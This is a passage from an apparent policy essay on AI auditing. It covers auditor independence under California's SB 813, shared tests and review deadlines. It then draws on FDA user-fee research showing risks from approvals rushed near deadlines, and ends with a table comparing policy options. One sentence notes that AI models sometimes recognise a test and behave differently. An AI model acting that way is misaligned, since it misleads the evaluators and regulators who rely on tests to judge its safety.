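Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI labs, according to CalMatters. SB 813 forbids designated auditors to accept payment that depends on their findings, but an auditor can still fear losing the next contract. California's panel suggested that the state consider assigning auditors to companies, which would remove most of that fear. It also suggested that the state be able to revoke the licences of auditors that lacked independence or expertise.

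Authorities would save time and staff by accepting one another's tests. If three authorities each require a six-week test and the same evaluators have to run them in turn, a developer waits 18 weeks. If the authorities accept a single test, it waits six. If three separate teams could run the tests at once, the developer would wait six weeks either way, but accepting a single test would free two teams to examine something else. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that SB 813 directs California to accept earlier audits that meet substantially similar requirements. A weak shared test, however, would mislead every authority that relied on it.

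Deadlines are easy to impose, but they suit some reviews badly. Bodkin and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for AI audits, and every level above the lowest takes months of deep access to the company. That work can't be done in 30 days before a release. An evaluator who has worked inside the company since before training began could give a useful answer in a week, because most of the work would already be finished. Mondaq reported that California Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked for advice on placing verification organisations on site.

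### What happened when drug reviewers got money and deadlines

American drug approval is a rare case in which a government tried to speed up a safety review and researchers measured the results. A company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. By the early 1990s, companies and patients were complaining that the FDA took too long to review applications.

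The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 made drug manufacturers pay fees, which the FDA used to hire more reviewers. In return, the agency agreed that by 1997 it would finish reviewing 90 percent of standard applications within 12 months, and 90 percent of those for the most important new drugs within six. These deadlines applied to the decision, so the FDA could meet them by turning a drug down or asking for more evidence.

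The median approval time for standard new drugs in the US fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001, according to the US General Accounting Office's *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times, Withdrawals, and Other Agency Activities* (2002). Extra staff seem to explain much of the gain. In *Approval Times for New Drugs* (2003), Carpenter, Chernew and colleagues concluded that the amount of funding for FDA staff affected review times more than whether it came from companies or taxpayers. If so, a government could get most of the speedup by paying for reviewers itself, without making them depend on the companies they review.

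The deadlines also had a drawback. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that approvals began to bunch in the weeks before a deadline. Compared with drugs approved at other times, drugs approved in the last two months before their deadlines had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind.

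The estimate for withdrawals was very uncertain because few drugs are withdrawn, and its 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff replied in the same journal that the data contained errors and that their own analysis did not support the conclusion. Carpenter's team corrected the data and said the main pattern still held. In a later study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter and other colleagues again linked approvals just before a deadline to more safety problems, and suggested that the deadlines cut short discussion late in the review.

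The difficulty of the drugs might also explain the pattern. Difficult drugs take longer to judge, so more of them may still be under review near the deadline, and they may be riskier however carefully reviewers examine them. But the comparison group in the 2008 study included drugs approved after their deadlines, many of which must also have been difficult. Deadlines weren't assigned at random, so the studies can't show how much of the extra risk came from haste.

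Faster review can also do more good than harm. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that earlier access to drugs under the Act saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. It put the years lost to drugs later withdrawn at about 56,000, a deliberately high estimate. The General Accounting Office had found that the share of new drugs withdrawn for safety reasons rose from 3.1 percent in the eight years before the Act to 3.5 percent in the eight years after. The overall share can stay almost flat even if rushed approvals are more dangerous, since the additional reviewers may have made the others safer.

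The most useful lesson for AI is to add reviewers before setting deadlines, and to monitor decisions made in the last days of the review period. A regulator could also let reviewers pause the deadline when a test reveals something new. The comparison does not hold in other respects.

Drug companies had reason to pay the FDA fees for faster reviews because they need its approval to sell a drug. American AI developers don't need government approval to release a model, so they have less reason to pay for a faster decision. An unreleased model can also help its developer build the next one, while a drug awaiting approval does nothing for its maker's research.

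Evidence about an AI model's safety is also harder to judge than evidence from a drug trial. A tablet has the same chemistry in a clinical trial as in a pharmacy, and reviewers have long experience of judging trials. AI developers change their models often, the models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently, and experts haven't agreed on what a model must show to count as safe. Extra reviewers speed up a review when everyone knows what to look for, so some of the money for AI reviews would have to go into working out what reviewers should look for.

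The harm from a mistaken approval also differs between drugs and AI models. A bad drug injures the people who take it, and the FDA can have it withdrawn, but a model that helps design later models, or whose weights anyone can download, may be impossible to recall. Delay can do harm too, since patients can die while a useful drug awaits approval, and a delayed AI model might also have helped with medicine. A government therefore can't use the estimate of lives saved by faster drug review to decide how long an AI review should take.

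### The options compared

The same rule can have very different effects on speed depending on whether review or compute is the binding constraint.

| Option | Step affected | Effect on speed if review binds | Effect on speed if compute binds | Main way it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund or license more evaluators | Outside testing | Faster where work waits for their tests | Almost none | Evaluators depend on the companies they test |
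| Set deadlines for official reviews | Approval | Faster decisions | Almost none | Officials approve hard cases in a hurry |
| Accept other authorities' tests | Release in several places | Faster, and frees evaluators | Almost none | One weak test misleads everyone |
| Make developers report research automation | None directly | Slightly slower, since reports take staff time | Almost none | Definitions miss most of the activity |
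| License large training runs | Training | Slower, as another queue forms | Slower if processors stand idle | Developers split runs or move them abroad |
| Delay internal use of new models | Research on the next model | Little change, unless the new model would do the reviewing | Little change, unless it would make experiments cheaper | Companies use unfinished versions or claim exemptions |
| Cap compute for automated research | Experiments and agents | Little change until the cap is very tight | Slower at once | Companies relabel or hide the computing |
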